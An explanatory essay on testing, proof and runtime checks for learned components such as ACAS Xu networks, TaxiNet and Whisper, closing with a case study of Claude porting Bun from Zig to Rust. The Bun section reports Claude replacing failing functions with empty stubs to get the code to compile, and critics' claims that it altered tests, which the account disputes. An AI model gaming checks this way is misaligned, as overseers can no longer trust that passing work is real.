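# Proof, testing and runtime checks for learned components that must perform a specified transformation

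## What it means to trust a learned component with a transformation

A learned component, such as a neural network or a language model that does one job, is part of a larger system. Its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The rest of the system relies on it to perform a transformation, a definite mapping from inputs to outputs, for example from a camera image to a position or from a recording to the spoken words. Makers of aircraft, power stations and medical devices have long had methods for showing that a conventional program does its job, and they call this work assurance. Much of it depends on reading and tracing the program, which is hard to do with a learned component.

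Four examples show most of the difficulties. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes its turning advice from a table of 600 million numbers occupying over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. In TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its angle to that line from a camera image, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns recordings in 99 languages into text. The fourth example is a language model that translates programs, for instance from C to Rust, and must preserve their behaviour.

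### Why reading the code does not settle it

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes how civil aviation assures conventional software. Engineers refine the requirements into a specification, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and then refine the specification into program logic. At each step, they must show how the result traces back to the requirements. For the most critical code, tests must also produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within a decision. A reviewer who finds a line of code that sounds an alarm below 500 feet can ask which requirement the line serves and whether 500 is the right number.

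A neural network's code is a few loops that multiply, add and pass the results to the next layer. Its behaviour depends on stored numbers called weights, which an optimisation procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the training examples. Goodloe describes this as "the data is the algorithm". With different weights, the same loops do a different job.

Size is only part of why learned networks are hard to inspect. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the best-known ACAS Xu networks, a set of 45 with six hidden layers of 50 units each. Each network has about 13,000 weights, which would fit on a few dozen printed pages, but a reader could not tell from them which way the aircraft will turn without doing the calculation for each encounter. Perception networks are far larger. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled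 Systems* (2020) describes one for runway tracking with around 100 layers, more than two million weights and 216,000 numbers in every input image. Coverage testing can still be applied to networks, but Goodloe points out that tests can easily activate every unit and that doing so means little.

Reading the training data gives only limited help in predicting what a learned component will do. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) treats the data as the component's real specification, but an incomplete one, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the component behaving smoothly between the examples. The component may also have learned the wrong cue from them, like the classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing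 System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem with TaxiNet, which did badly on clear afternoons for no obvious reason. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the camera frame shortly after noon. When they switched shadows off in the flight simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared. They had to find this out by experiment because the network's weights aren't labelled with the features they respond to.

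### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says a learned component works may mean any of three things. Here, f(x) is the component's output on input x, and φ(x, y) is the specification, which is true when y is an acceptable output for x.

- The component is right on every input in a stated set D: for every x in D, φ(x, f(x)) holds. Establishing this takes a proof, and a single counterexample, an input in D that violates the specification, refutes it.
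- The component fails at most at a given rate p on inputs like those in use: if x comes at random from the distribution P of such inputs, φ(x, f(x)) is false with probability at most p. This is a statistical claim.
- This particular output is right: φ(x₀, f(x₀)) holds for the input x₀ that has just arrived. A check of the one output can establish it.

Suppose the specification for the collision-avoidance networks is that a network's advisory must match the table's. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 98.5% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of the states where it gives a turn.

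Suppose that a drone flies in quiet airspace, where one state in a hundred calls for a turn, and that states within each kind are equally likely. One of the five networks agrees with the table on 97.8% of clear states and 57.4% of states that call for a turn, so it would depart from the table on about 2.6% of inputs. An operator could correctly claim a failure rate below 3%, even though the network doesn't match the table on every input and its advisory is wrong about two times in five when the drone needs to turn. In airspace where half the states call for a turn, the same network would have a failure rate of about 22%.

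A proof can hold while the other two claims fail. Boniol and colleagues proved that the tables give "clear of conflict" whenever a slower aircraft is directly behind at a distance of 8,500 to 62,000 feet. The same proof for the network would not cover crossing traffic, so the 22% in busy airspace would not change, and any one advisory there could still be wrong. A proof would establish the other two claims only if D included every input that can occur and φ required everything the system needs.

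A check can likewise succeed on a component that deserves neither of the broader claims. Look up the present state in the table, find the same advisory, and this advisory is right, whatever the network outputs a second later. For ACAS Xu the check is a little absurd, because an aircraft that carried the table would have no need of the network. (Boniol and colleagues have in fact packed the tables' advisories, with no approximation, into less than 3 MB per table, though their version handles only one intruding aircraft at a time.)

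The percentages deserve some caution. Julian and colleagues reported that a network trained with their preferred method kept 90 to 94% of the table's turning advisories, well above the 57 to 70% in the later comparison. The later comparison used five tables of about 90 million states each, while the 2018 table had 120 million states in total. The networks may therefore have been trained on an earlier version of the table, which may explain some of the mismatch. On either set of figures, some of the three claims can hold while others fail.

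### Failure rates and the inputs behind them

The failure rate is the probability that the component violates its specification, per use or per hour of operation. It depends on the probability distribution of the inputs the component receives in use, called the operational profile, so a rate quoted without its profile means very little.

The failure rate measured for Whisper, a speech recogniser, depends on the recordings and on what counts as a failure. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured a word error rate of 3.5% for the large-v3 version on a standard set of clean English speech. On 42 clips of room tone without speech, the same version output words for 61.9% of them. He also searched seven collections of recordings for clips on which a recogniser invented text or repeated itself. The share of such clips ranged from 0.01% in curated read speech to 54.7% in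 noisy YouTube audio. If a lone full stop also counts as a failure, the failure rate on the room-tone clips rises from 61.9% to 100%.

This is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its sample of 42 clips is small, but other measurements are consistent with its findings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports how often several newer speech models invent text. For Qwen3-Omni, the rate is 0.007% on English benchmarks and 1.8% on speech that mixes languages, about 250 times higher. The English rate is therefore a poor guide for a user who switches between Malay and English in mid-sentence.

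A measured failure rate can just as easily be too high. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to real earnings calls and mark invented text in the output of seven speech recognisers. The listeners found it in 21 to 44% of transcripts, depending on the recogniser. But the researchers had chosen the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, in order to collect many failures, and they warn that the percentages do not reflect ordinary use. Invented phrases also turned up in transcripts with a word error rate as low as about 6%, so even in ordinary use, a low error rate does not guarantee that a transcript is free of them.

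### Oracles, verifiers and the right requirement

All these figures depend on an oracle, which is whatever decides if a test's output is right. For ACAS Xu, the oracle is its table. For TaxiNet, the flight simulator supplies the true position, and for a translated program, the original can be run on the same input. Speech needs a human listener, and even then the oracle is unreliable. Barański and colleagues' annotators often found the dataset's reference transcripts wrong, and could not make out the words in 14% of the examples. Goodloe argues more generally that when a set of examples is the only specification, nothing defines the right answer for an input outside the set.

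A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a component has a given property. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a verifier that never reaches a conclusion is also sound. Many sound verifiers fail to prove some true properties because they analyse a simplified model of the network that allows behaviours the real network does not have. An inconclusive result creates extra work but does not give false assurance, whereas an unsound verifier can certify a component that fails.

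A test or proof is no more useful than the requirement it addresses, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the component meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the component, or the system around it, is fit for its purpose. For ACAS Xu, verification includes checking whether the component agrees with the table, and validation includes checking whether the system keeps aircraft apart.

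In millions of simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that their networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, despite departing from it. They attribute this to the networks smoothing out artefacts of the table's coarse grid. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found the compression unsafe by analysing the network and the moving aircraft together as a loop, where most earlier proofs had treated the network alone. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory and an intruder that flies straight. The two results are compatible because Julian and colleagues estimated how often encounters go badly, while Bak and Tran looked for any encounter that could.

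### How much assurance, and of what

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) tie the assurance a system needs to the harm it could do. They argue that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify its hazards, quantify them and derive the required level of assurance from them. On a rough scale, weak assurance means about one failure in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion. If these rates count failures per output and a component produces one output per second, weak assurance allows a failure about every 17 minutes, modest assurance one every 12 days, and strong assurance one every 32 years. No practical amount of random testing can demonstrate strong assurance.

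The learned components that have been measured rank low on the scale. The best English figure above, seven invented transcripts in 100,000, is better than weak but well short of modest, and it counts only one kind of failure on one kind of speech. TaxiNet did far worse. Boeing required it to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centre line. Fremont and colleagues tested a relaxed requirement, under which the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Of over 4,000 randomly sampled simulated runs, 55.2% met this requirement. When the researchers gave the controller true positions instead of the network's estimates, every failed run they repeated succeeded, so the network was at fault. Retraining raised the success rate to 82 or 83%. The runs started up to 8 m off centre and covered every hour of daylight and all sorts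 of weather, so these are not rates for an aircraft in service, but failing about one run in six is still far from even weak assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two perspectives on assurance. Under the "trustworthy" perspective, engineers seek assurance of the learned component itself through better training, more thorough tests and proofs about the network. Under the "dependability" perspective, they trust the component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, preferably conventional ones they can fully understand. Their 2025 paper describes the same contrast as "safe AI" against "safe use of AI" and favours the second.

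Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that whether to rely on guards depends on how much of the system is learned. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering from which to build guards. At the other extreme, a general-purpose language model doing office work or programming has little around it besides a prompt, and they find correctness in such work hard even to specify. Correctness is easier to specify for program translation than for most programming, because the original program already defines what the new one must do. Perception is difficult with or without guards. A guard meant to catch a misread camera image has to perceive the scene somehow, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may need its own learned component.

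## Writing down what the component must do

The specification for ACAS Xu required each advisory to match a table, and the one for TaxiNet required it to keep an aircraft near the runway centerline. Ways of specifying correct behavior differ mainly in how many incorrect components they accept.

### Equality and refinement

The most demanding specification names a reference function g and requires f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the stated set D. For the collision-avoidance networks, the table can serve as g. The component must then reproduce any mistakes g makes on D, so a network equal to the table would also have the artefacts of the table's coarse grid.

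For translated programs, equality is usually the wrong demand, and compilers show why. LLVM, the framework behind many compilers, rewrites fragments of a program into faster fragments. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, call the old fragment the source and the new one the target, and define correctness as refinement. The definition depends on what the source does with a given input:

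- If the source returns a well-defined value, the target must return the same value.
- If the source returns "poison", the target may return poison or any other value. Poison marks the result of an operation that broke a promise, such as an addition that overflowed although the program declared that it never would. It spreads to whatever the program computes from it.
- If the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, for instance by dividing by zero, the target may do anything at all.

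In the first two cases, the target must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour. Poison is harmless while nothing depends on it, so if the target divided by zero where the source returned poison, it could crash a program that used to run.

For example, a source fragment might compute whether x + 1 > x for an 8-bit signed integer x, which ranges from −128 to 127, with the addition declared never to overflow. The answer is "true" for 255 of the 256 possible inputs, but at x = 127 the addition overflows and the answer is poison. A compiler could usefully replace the whole calculation with the constant "true". This breaks equality, because the two fragments differ at x = 127, but it is a valid refinement. The opposite replacement is wrong because it would turn a well-defined "true" into poison at x = 127. Refinement therefore works in only one direction. It becomes equality when the source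 has no undefined behaviour, but optimisers routinely exploit undefined behaviour.

Refinement allows any behavior on inputs for which the source program's behavior is undefined. If a C program writes past the end of an array on some input, a translation that wipes the disk on that input still refines the program. Refinement also preserves any source bug that produces a well-defined answer.

Translation from C to Rust has the opposite problem: C code often specifies more than its programmer meant. The blog post *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* gives the example of a loop counter, which in C is an ordinary variable with an address. The loop can pass that address to a function that changes the counter, which the usual Rust loop doesn't permit. A translator that kept every such guarantee would have to produce "unsafe" Rust, without the memory safety that was the reason for translating.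 The post concludes that the task is underspecified, and adds that Rust has no complete formal semantics against which to prove a translation correct. Someone who wants natural Rust must therefore decide which of the C program's guarantees to give up, for example by requiring only that both programs produce the same output.

### Conditions, relations and examples

Where no reference function exists, engineers can state a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, and require that whenever P(x) holds, Q(x, f(x)) holds too. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) derives such a requirement from Virginia's law against following too closely: if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the driving network must not accelerate. This requirement is deliberately weaker than the law, since a two-second gap at 50 km/h is about 28 metres and the law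 may also call for braking. Any violation of the requirement therefore violates the law, but a car that holds its speed nine metres behind a lorry passes, as does one that accelerates twelve metres behind it. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends partial specifications like this one, on the grounds that a complete specification for a learned model is out of reach.

A specification can also relate two outputs without fixing either: if x₁ and x₂ stand in relation R, then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must stand in relation S. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives the example of a network that decides on loans. If it approves one applicant, it should approve another who earns more and is otherwise the same. Similarly, a program translator can be required to produce translations that behave alike when given two equivalent C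 programs, such as two that differ only in variable names. This is easy to test because it needs no oracle for either translation. However, a component that is consistently wrong can still satisfy such a specification. A translator that turned every program into the same empty program would pass, as would a loan network that rejected every applicant.

Local robustness fixes one input x₀ and a distance ε, and requires f(x) = f(x₀) for every x within ε of x₀. For a photograph of a stop sign, it might require that the label stay the same when no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2%. A network can meet this requirement and still be wrong on inputs farther than ε from x₀, or on x₀ itself. Seshia and colleagues also give a version that compares the network's output with the correct label. This rules out an error at x₀, but somebody has to supply the label.

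Requiring the label to stay the same within ε of every input would rule out every useful classifier. One could change a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign in steps smaller than ε. If no step may change the label, both pictures get the same label, and by the same reasoning so does every other picture.

The weakest specification is a list of labelled examples, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, such as the training data. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) note that a trained network may not satisfy even that. The list doesn't constrain the output for any other input, so engineers try to spread the examples out. Rueß and Burton describe dividing the operating conditions by n yes-or-no features, which gives 2ⁿ combinations to cover, or over a billion for 30 features.

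### Why perception resists specification

Seshia and colleagues call it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception. A driver recognises a pedestrian at once, but nobody has managed to write "this image shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. For the images in Mozumder and colleagues' driving experiments, which measure 900 by 256 pixels in three colours, such a formula would take 691,200 numbers as input. Even a formula for "in the same lane" would have to cover solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, bends in the road and every kind of light.

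Local robustness is attractive because it needs only a distance between images, not a definition of a pedestrian. It also addresses a real defect. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts how researchers found that changes too small to see could flip the decisions of even the most accurate networks. Robustness has since become the property that researchers most often try to prove about perception networks.

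A network can be robust and still be wrong. A crude detector might average the brightness of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and report a pedestrian when the average exceeds 0.5. If a night-time photograph of a pedestrian has an average of 0.2, the detector misses the pedestrian. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, the average can't rise above 0.3, so the answer stays "no pedestrian" for every permitted change. This is a complete proof that the detector is locally robust around that photograph.

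Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a system needs accuracy from perception, not robustness. They cite the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A proof that each classifier ignored small changes in its input would not have addressed this, because the fault lay in how the car combined the classifications over time.

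### Specifying the system, or the scene

Seshia and colleagues proposed two ways around the problem. One is to specify the whole system instead of the network. For automatic emergency braking, the requirement is that a moving vehicle must stay more than some distance Δ from every obstacle. This requirement is precise and refers to distances on the road instead of pixels, but it does not give the network its own specification. In their earlier work, they used the system-level specification only to guide the search for inputs that make the system fail.

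Rueß and Burton describe how one might derive the network's specification by working backwards from the controller. An engineer computes the weakest precondition for the controller's program to keep the system safe, which is the set of all scene descriptions that lead the controller to a safe action. The perception network must then produce one of those descriptions whenever the present state is safe. For example, if TaxiNet's controller kept the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centre line as long as every position estimate was off by at most half a metre, the network would be required to estimate position to within half a metre. This specifies how accurate the network must be, which a robustness requirement does not. But Rueß and Burton acknowledge that the calculation needs suitable simplifications to be feasible, and it doesn't define which position each image corresponds to.

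Seshia and colleagues' other proposal is to describe a scene by meaningful variables s, such as the positions of cars and the shape of the road, and to assume a rendering procedure R that turns s into an image. A specification can then require similar scenes to produce similar outputs: if s is close to s′, then f(R(s)) is close to f(R(s′)). Closeness is measured between scenes, so moving a car slightly counts as a small change even if it alters thousands of pixels. Because the engineer chooses s, they also know the right output for each image. The guarantee covers only images that R can produce, and simulated images may lack the worn road paint and low sun of real ones.

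Later work has mostly replaced the renderer or the missing formula with another trained model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduces "specification networks". If g is a second network trained to recognise pedestrians, the requirement on the driving network f could be that f decelerates whenever g reports a pedestrian. Both networks are mathematical functions, so a verifier can work with them. The paper suggests that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply the reference networks.

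Mozumder and colleagues use trained models to produce tests. They wrote 23 requirements for four image datasets, using a fixed vocabulary of features. In one requirement, the precondition is that the image shows an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, and the postcondition is that it receives one of the 59 labels for kinds of bird. Software tags the training images with these features. An image generator, fine-tuned on the images that match a precondition, then produces new images that should also satisfy it, so the tester only has to check the postcondition.

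With either method, a second learned component defines what counts as a pedestrian or a bird, so its errors leave gaps in the specification. If g misses a pedestrian in dark clothes, the rule "whenever g reports a pedestrian, f decelerates" holds for that image no matter what f does. If both networks learned from the same photographs, they may well miss the same people.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) favours a contract between the perception component and the rest of the system. The contract lists assumptions, such as sensor quality and the operational domain, and the properties the outputs should have if those assumptions hold. The component reports a position with an uncertainty and can also return "unknown". The paper states that such a contract documents what the designers expect and guarantees nothing by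 itself. In practice, the contract gives testers and runtime monitors something definite to check.

### When a language model drafts the specification

Writing formal specifications is slow, skilled work, and engineers increasingly give it to language models. The resulting specification can pass every formal check and still not mean what the engineer intended. For example, a program might be required to return the largest index in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting from zero, the answer is 1. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) shows one formula for this task that is too weak, because it also accepts −1 for that list, and another that is too strong, because it rejects −1 for lists where −1 is right. No program can check a formula directly against the user's intention,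 because that intention exists only in the user's head.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often this goes wrong. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a language model wrote programs and specifications in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples on a standard set of short programming tasks, but the proof concerned a predicate or function defined in the specification in only 1.9%. The second figure probably understates the share of good specifications, because it measures form rather than meaning and a simple postcondition can be useful without any such definition. Still, the verifier's acceptance rate is almost no guide to whether the specifications are good. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny specifications. In 60 of them, the specification was too weak, and the program was often easy to verify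 against it.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested model-written specifications on concrete cases. When the cases included only answers that a specification should accept, 77% of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications passed. This fell to 58% when the tests added wrong answers that a specification should reject, taken from a programming-contest site where competitors try to break each other's solutions. The pass rate fell from 82% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 59% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are not the newest models, but stronger ones may not remove the problem. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for C programs that each contained an error, which a faithful specification would expose. For every model tested, only about a quarter of the specifications exposed the error. The tools accepted more of the stronger models'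 specifications, but those specifications were not correspondingly more faithful.

People make these mistakes too. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes an earlier tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a language model audit flagged 80 of a benchmark's 161 reference specifications at least once. Some flags may be false alarms, but the mistakes the paper describes are easy to make. For example, one specification listed several alternatives, including "the result is none if and only if the list is empty". If the list is non-empty and the result is a number, both halves are false, so the "if and only if" is true and any number passes.

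A vacuity check catches the crudest errors. The engineer first confirms that at least one input satisfies the precondition, because if none does, every program meets the specification. The engineer then tries a trivial program, such as one that always returns zero. If that program verifies, the specification is too weak. Checking the specification against known cases catches subtler errors, provided the cases include wrong answers as well as right ones, as the drop from 77% to 58% shows. *DafnyCert* describes another test, which needs no list of answers and looks for two programs that both satisfy the specification but give different outputs for the same input. Finding such a pair is strong evidence of a gap when only one answer can be right, but some tasks allow more than one, such as returning any one of several shortest routes.

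Review remains necessary, and it is easier if the reviewer doesn't have to read logic. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) has one language model translate the formal text back into English and a second compare the translation with the original requirement. The first model isn't shown the requirement, because it might simply repeat it. However, the comparison is itself a judgement by a learned component. When *Verus-SpecGym* had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own drafts, the model approved 49 of 191 that the test cases had shown to be wrong. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can determine whether a specification is right, and suggests asking them about a few examples on which the likely readings differ. This takes little of the user's time, and a person can usually say what a program should return for one list even if they can't read the formula.

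### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the verification of a system into three questions, taken from a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States. The first, intent, is whether the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The second, correctness, is whether the implementation meets the specification. The third, innocuity, is whether any part of the implementation that the requirements don't call for could have an unacceptable effect.

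A drafted formula that accepts −1 for the wrong list doesn't capture what its writer intended, even if a program satisfies it. Local robustness doesn't capture what a pedestrian detector is meant to do either, because it doesn't refer to pedestrians. Tests and proofs address correctness, which is whether the component satisfies its specification. Engineers can make progress on the correctness of a learned component even if they can't read its weights.

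Innocuity is harder. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example from conventional software, a system needs a few trigonometric functions and the engineers install a whole library. They can list the functions that no requirement mentions, then remove them or show that nothing calls them. Engineers can't make a comparable list for a trained network, because no weight traces back to a requirement. TaxiNet's apparent sensitivity to the aircraft's shadow sat in the same weights that located the centre line, so no one could delete it as a separate routine.

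The question is larger for a language model that translates programs, because it can also write essays, give advice and follow instructions it finds in a comment, none of which is required of a translator. To show that these abilities are harmless, engineers would have to rule out unacceptable effects on every input, including inputs for which they never specified an output. Bloomfield and Rushby note some progress in linking learned concepts to particular groups of units inside a network, but consider it well short of the understanding that assurance would need.

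## Testing a translation against the original program

Program translation is among the most favourable cases for testing a learned component, because the original program can often serve as the oracle. The tests still cover only the inputs that a person chose or a machine generated.

### Using the original as the oracle

The easiest approach is to reuse the original program's tests, but this works only if they don't depend on the implementation language. A test that calls a function in the old program can't call its translation, so someone would have to translate the test too, and might repeat a misunderstanding made in translating the program. A test that runs the finished program, gives it input and examines the output works on either version. But such tests reach internal functions only indirectly, and they cover only the cases a programmer thought of.

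Differential testing uses the original program's output as the expected answer, so the tester doesn't have to prepare answers in advance. The tester decides which differences matter, runs both programs on the same input, and investigates any difference that does. Two correct programs may round differently in the last decimal place, and a server that handles requests in parallel may order its log differently on every run. Where the original's behaviour is undefined, a translation that refines it may do anything. The original's output counts as correct even when it comes from a bug, so a translation that fixes the bug will appear to fail.

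Fuzzing software generates test inputs automatically, by the thousand or the billion. Random bytes are easy to produce, but a parser rejects nearly all such inputs within the first few characters. A grammar-based fuzzer builds inputs that follow the rules of the format, so they get further, but it can't produce anything its grammar leaves out. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new parts of the program and alters them to reach more. Any of these methods can find crashes without an oracle, but to find wrong answers the tester needs one, such as the original program, to compare outputs with.

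### How Claude ported Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and a bundler. Its creator wrote it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and his team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs. In May 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude translated the whole program from Zig to Rust.

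In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he directed the work. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, so his account is not disinterested. But it is unusually detailed, including about what went wrong.

The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Instances of Claude then worked out how long each piece of memory had to stay valid, which programmers must specify in Rust but not in Zig. After a trial on three files, about 64 instances worked in parallel. At least two other instances reviewed the code each instance wrote. The reviewers were told to look for reasons the code was wrong, and they did not see the author's reasoning.

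The reviewers caught errors that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a pipe and then immediately freed the pipe's memory. The library closes pipes a moment after the call, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

The first full translation did not compile. After Sumner resolved circular dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When asked to get everything to compile, Claude began replacing the functions that failed with empty stubs. Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions, and the stubs stopped appearing within hours.

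Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript and runs on the finished program, so in principle the team could use it unchanged. Two days after the first full run on the project's build servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Claude kept revising the code until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. On Debian Linux, this meant 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code on 14 May, 11 days after the start. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

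In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating such a rewrite elsewhere. Few programs of Bun's size have a test suite that works equally well on a version in another language.

### Nineteen regressions

Sumner's account lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

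The clearest example is an assertion, a line that checks something the programmer believes to be true. Simplified, the Zig code was `assert(insertStale(file) == index)`. This line adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to update a running web page, and checks that the file is in the expected position. Claude translated it as `debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)`.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so every build evaluates its argument, which adds the file. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands before it compiles the code. In a debug build, which developers use to find faults, it expands to the same check. In a release build, which users get, it expands to nothing, so the call that adds the file is removed too. Page updates then failed for some React projects.

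Debug builds still added the file, so a test on one could not have caught this. Catching it required a release-build test that updated a React project of the right kind and checked the result. Every test passed before the merge, so the suite can't have included such a test. The reviewers also missed it, which is understandable because the two lines match almost word for word.

Three other regressions needed equally specific conditions:

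- Bun can read text stored in two-byte units. If the data had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one, while the Rust version crashed.
- Claude left a temporary value of 64 in place of a block size of 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- Bun prints coloured text by replacing markers such as `<r>`. The Zig version replaced them before inserting package names, and the Rust version afterwards. The end of an inserted link could then damage the marker that followed, so the package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

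Differential testing would have exposed the odd-byte error on the first input of odd length, and the stray letter on the first comparison of the printed output. The filename limit is harder to expose, because the tester would need a project with over 270,000 filenames. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a blog post in favour of the port, notes that the stray letter appeared in a preview build, not a stable release.

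Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is a low number, but it includes only the errors people had found by 8 July, six weeks before the first stable release. By then the port had many users, because Anthropic had built it into Claude Code, its programming tool, in June. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code included the port by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy. But all these users were running the same application, so they used only the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs.

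### The critics and the altered tests

Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects to relying on the test suite at all. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun project, so he isn't neutral either. Sumner had justified the port by citing the many bugs in the Zig version, none of which the same suite had caught. Kelley asks, "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" He doubts that the suite could be adequate for "1 million lines of unreviewed slop" if it wasn't for the Zig code.

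Calling the code "unreviewed" is unfair unless only human review counts, since model instances reviewed every line and Sumner read much of it himself. The rest of the objection is stronger, because a test suite can miss new bugs in the same places it missed old ones, and the 19 regressions show that this happened. A port is meant to preserve behaviour, though, so a suite that missed many old bugs could still catch most new ones.

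Kelley also disputes Sumner's account that the team fuzzed its Zig code around the clock. He recalls the team telling him on calls that it fuzzed nothing. Both can be right if the fuzzing began after those calls.

Critics also accused Claude of changing the tests to make them pass. The accusation spread quickly after the merge, and heise online's *AI Porting* reported it along with the first bugs that were in the port but not in the Zig version. On Hacker News, xiphias2 wrote that the port was solving failing tests "by changing the tests themselves". Sumner replied that this was false. The merge had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and most of the additions were new tests. Nobody had deleted a test file, skipped an existing test or removed an assertion from one. Five new tests, marked as skipped or still to do, recorded known bugs in the port.

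Sumner acknowledged changing one kind of test. Some tests gave a parser 25,000 levels of nested data and required it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so it parsed all 25,000 levels without an error, and the team raised the number to 200,000. The port failed the original test if the specification is that it must behave the same as the old program. But if the specification is that the parser must never crash on deep nesting, raising the number was reasonable, because 25,000 was just a way to reach the limit.

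Another commenter pointed to a one-millisecond pause that the port had added to a test. Others replied that the pause seemed to have been there originally and that the change restored it. xiphias2 welcomed Sumner's figures but argued that the test changes should have come first, in a separate batch that people could review. This argument is fair, because several readers couldn't get GitHub to display the merge.

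The most detailed outside examination of the port is michaellady (2026), *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*. The author used AI agents for it and had to correct one of its main findings, so its details need care. It reports that the team adjusted several tests in the last 48 hours before the merge. It also reports that the instructions for the main testing phase used the existing tests as the only oracle and did not call for comparing the two programs' behaviour, although the Zig version still ran.

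The same analysis describes an internal audit of errors that appear only in optimised code. Rust's compiler may assume that nothing else changes a piece of data while one part of the program has exclusive access to it. Bun's JavaScript callbacks can break that assumption, and the program then keeps using an outdated value. The audit started from 277 suspicious places and confirmed errors in 23 by inspecting the machine code. According to michaellady, 22 of them were fixed before the merge and one was missed.

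### After the release

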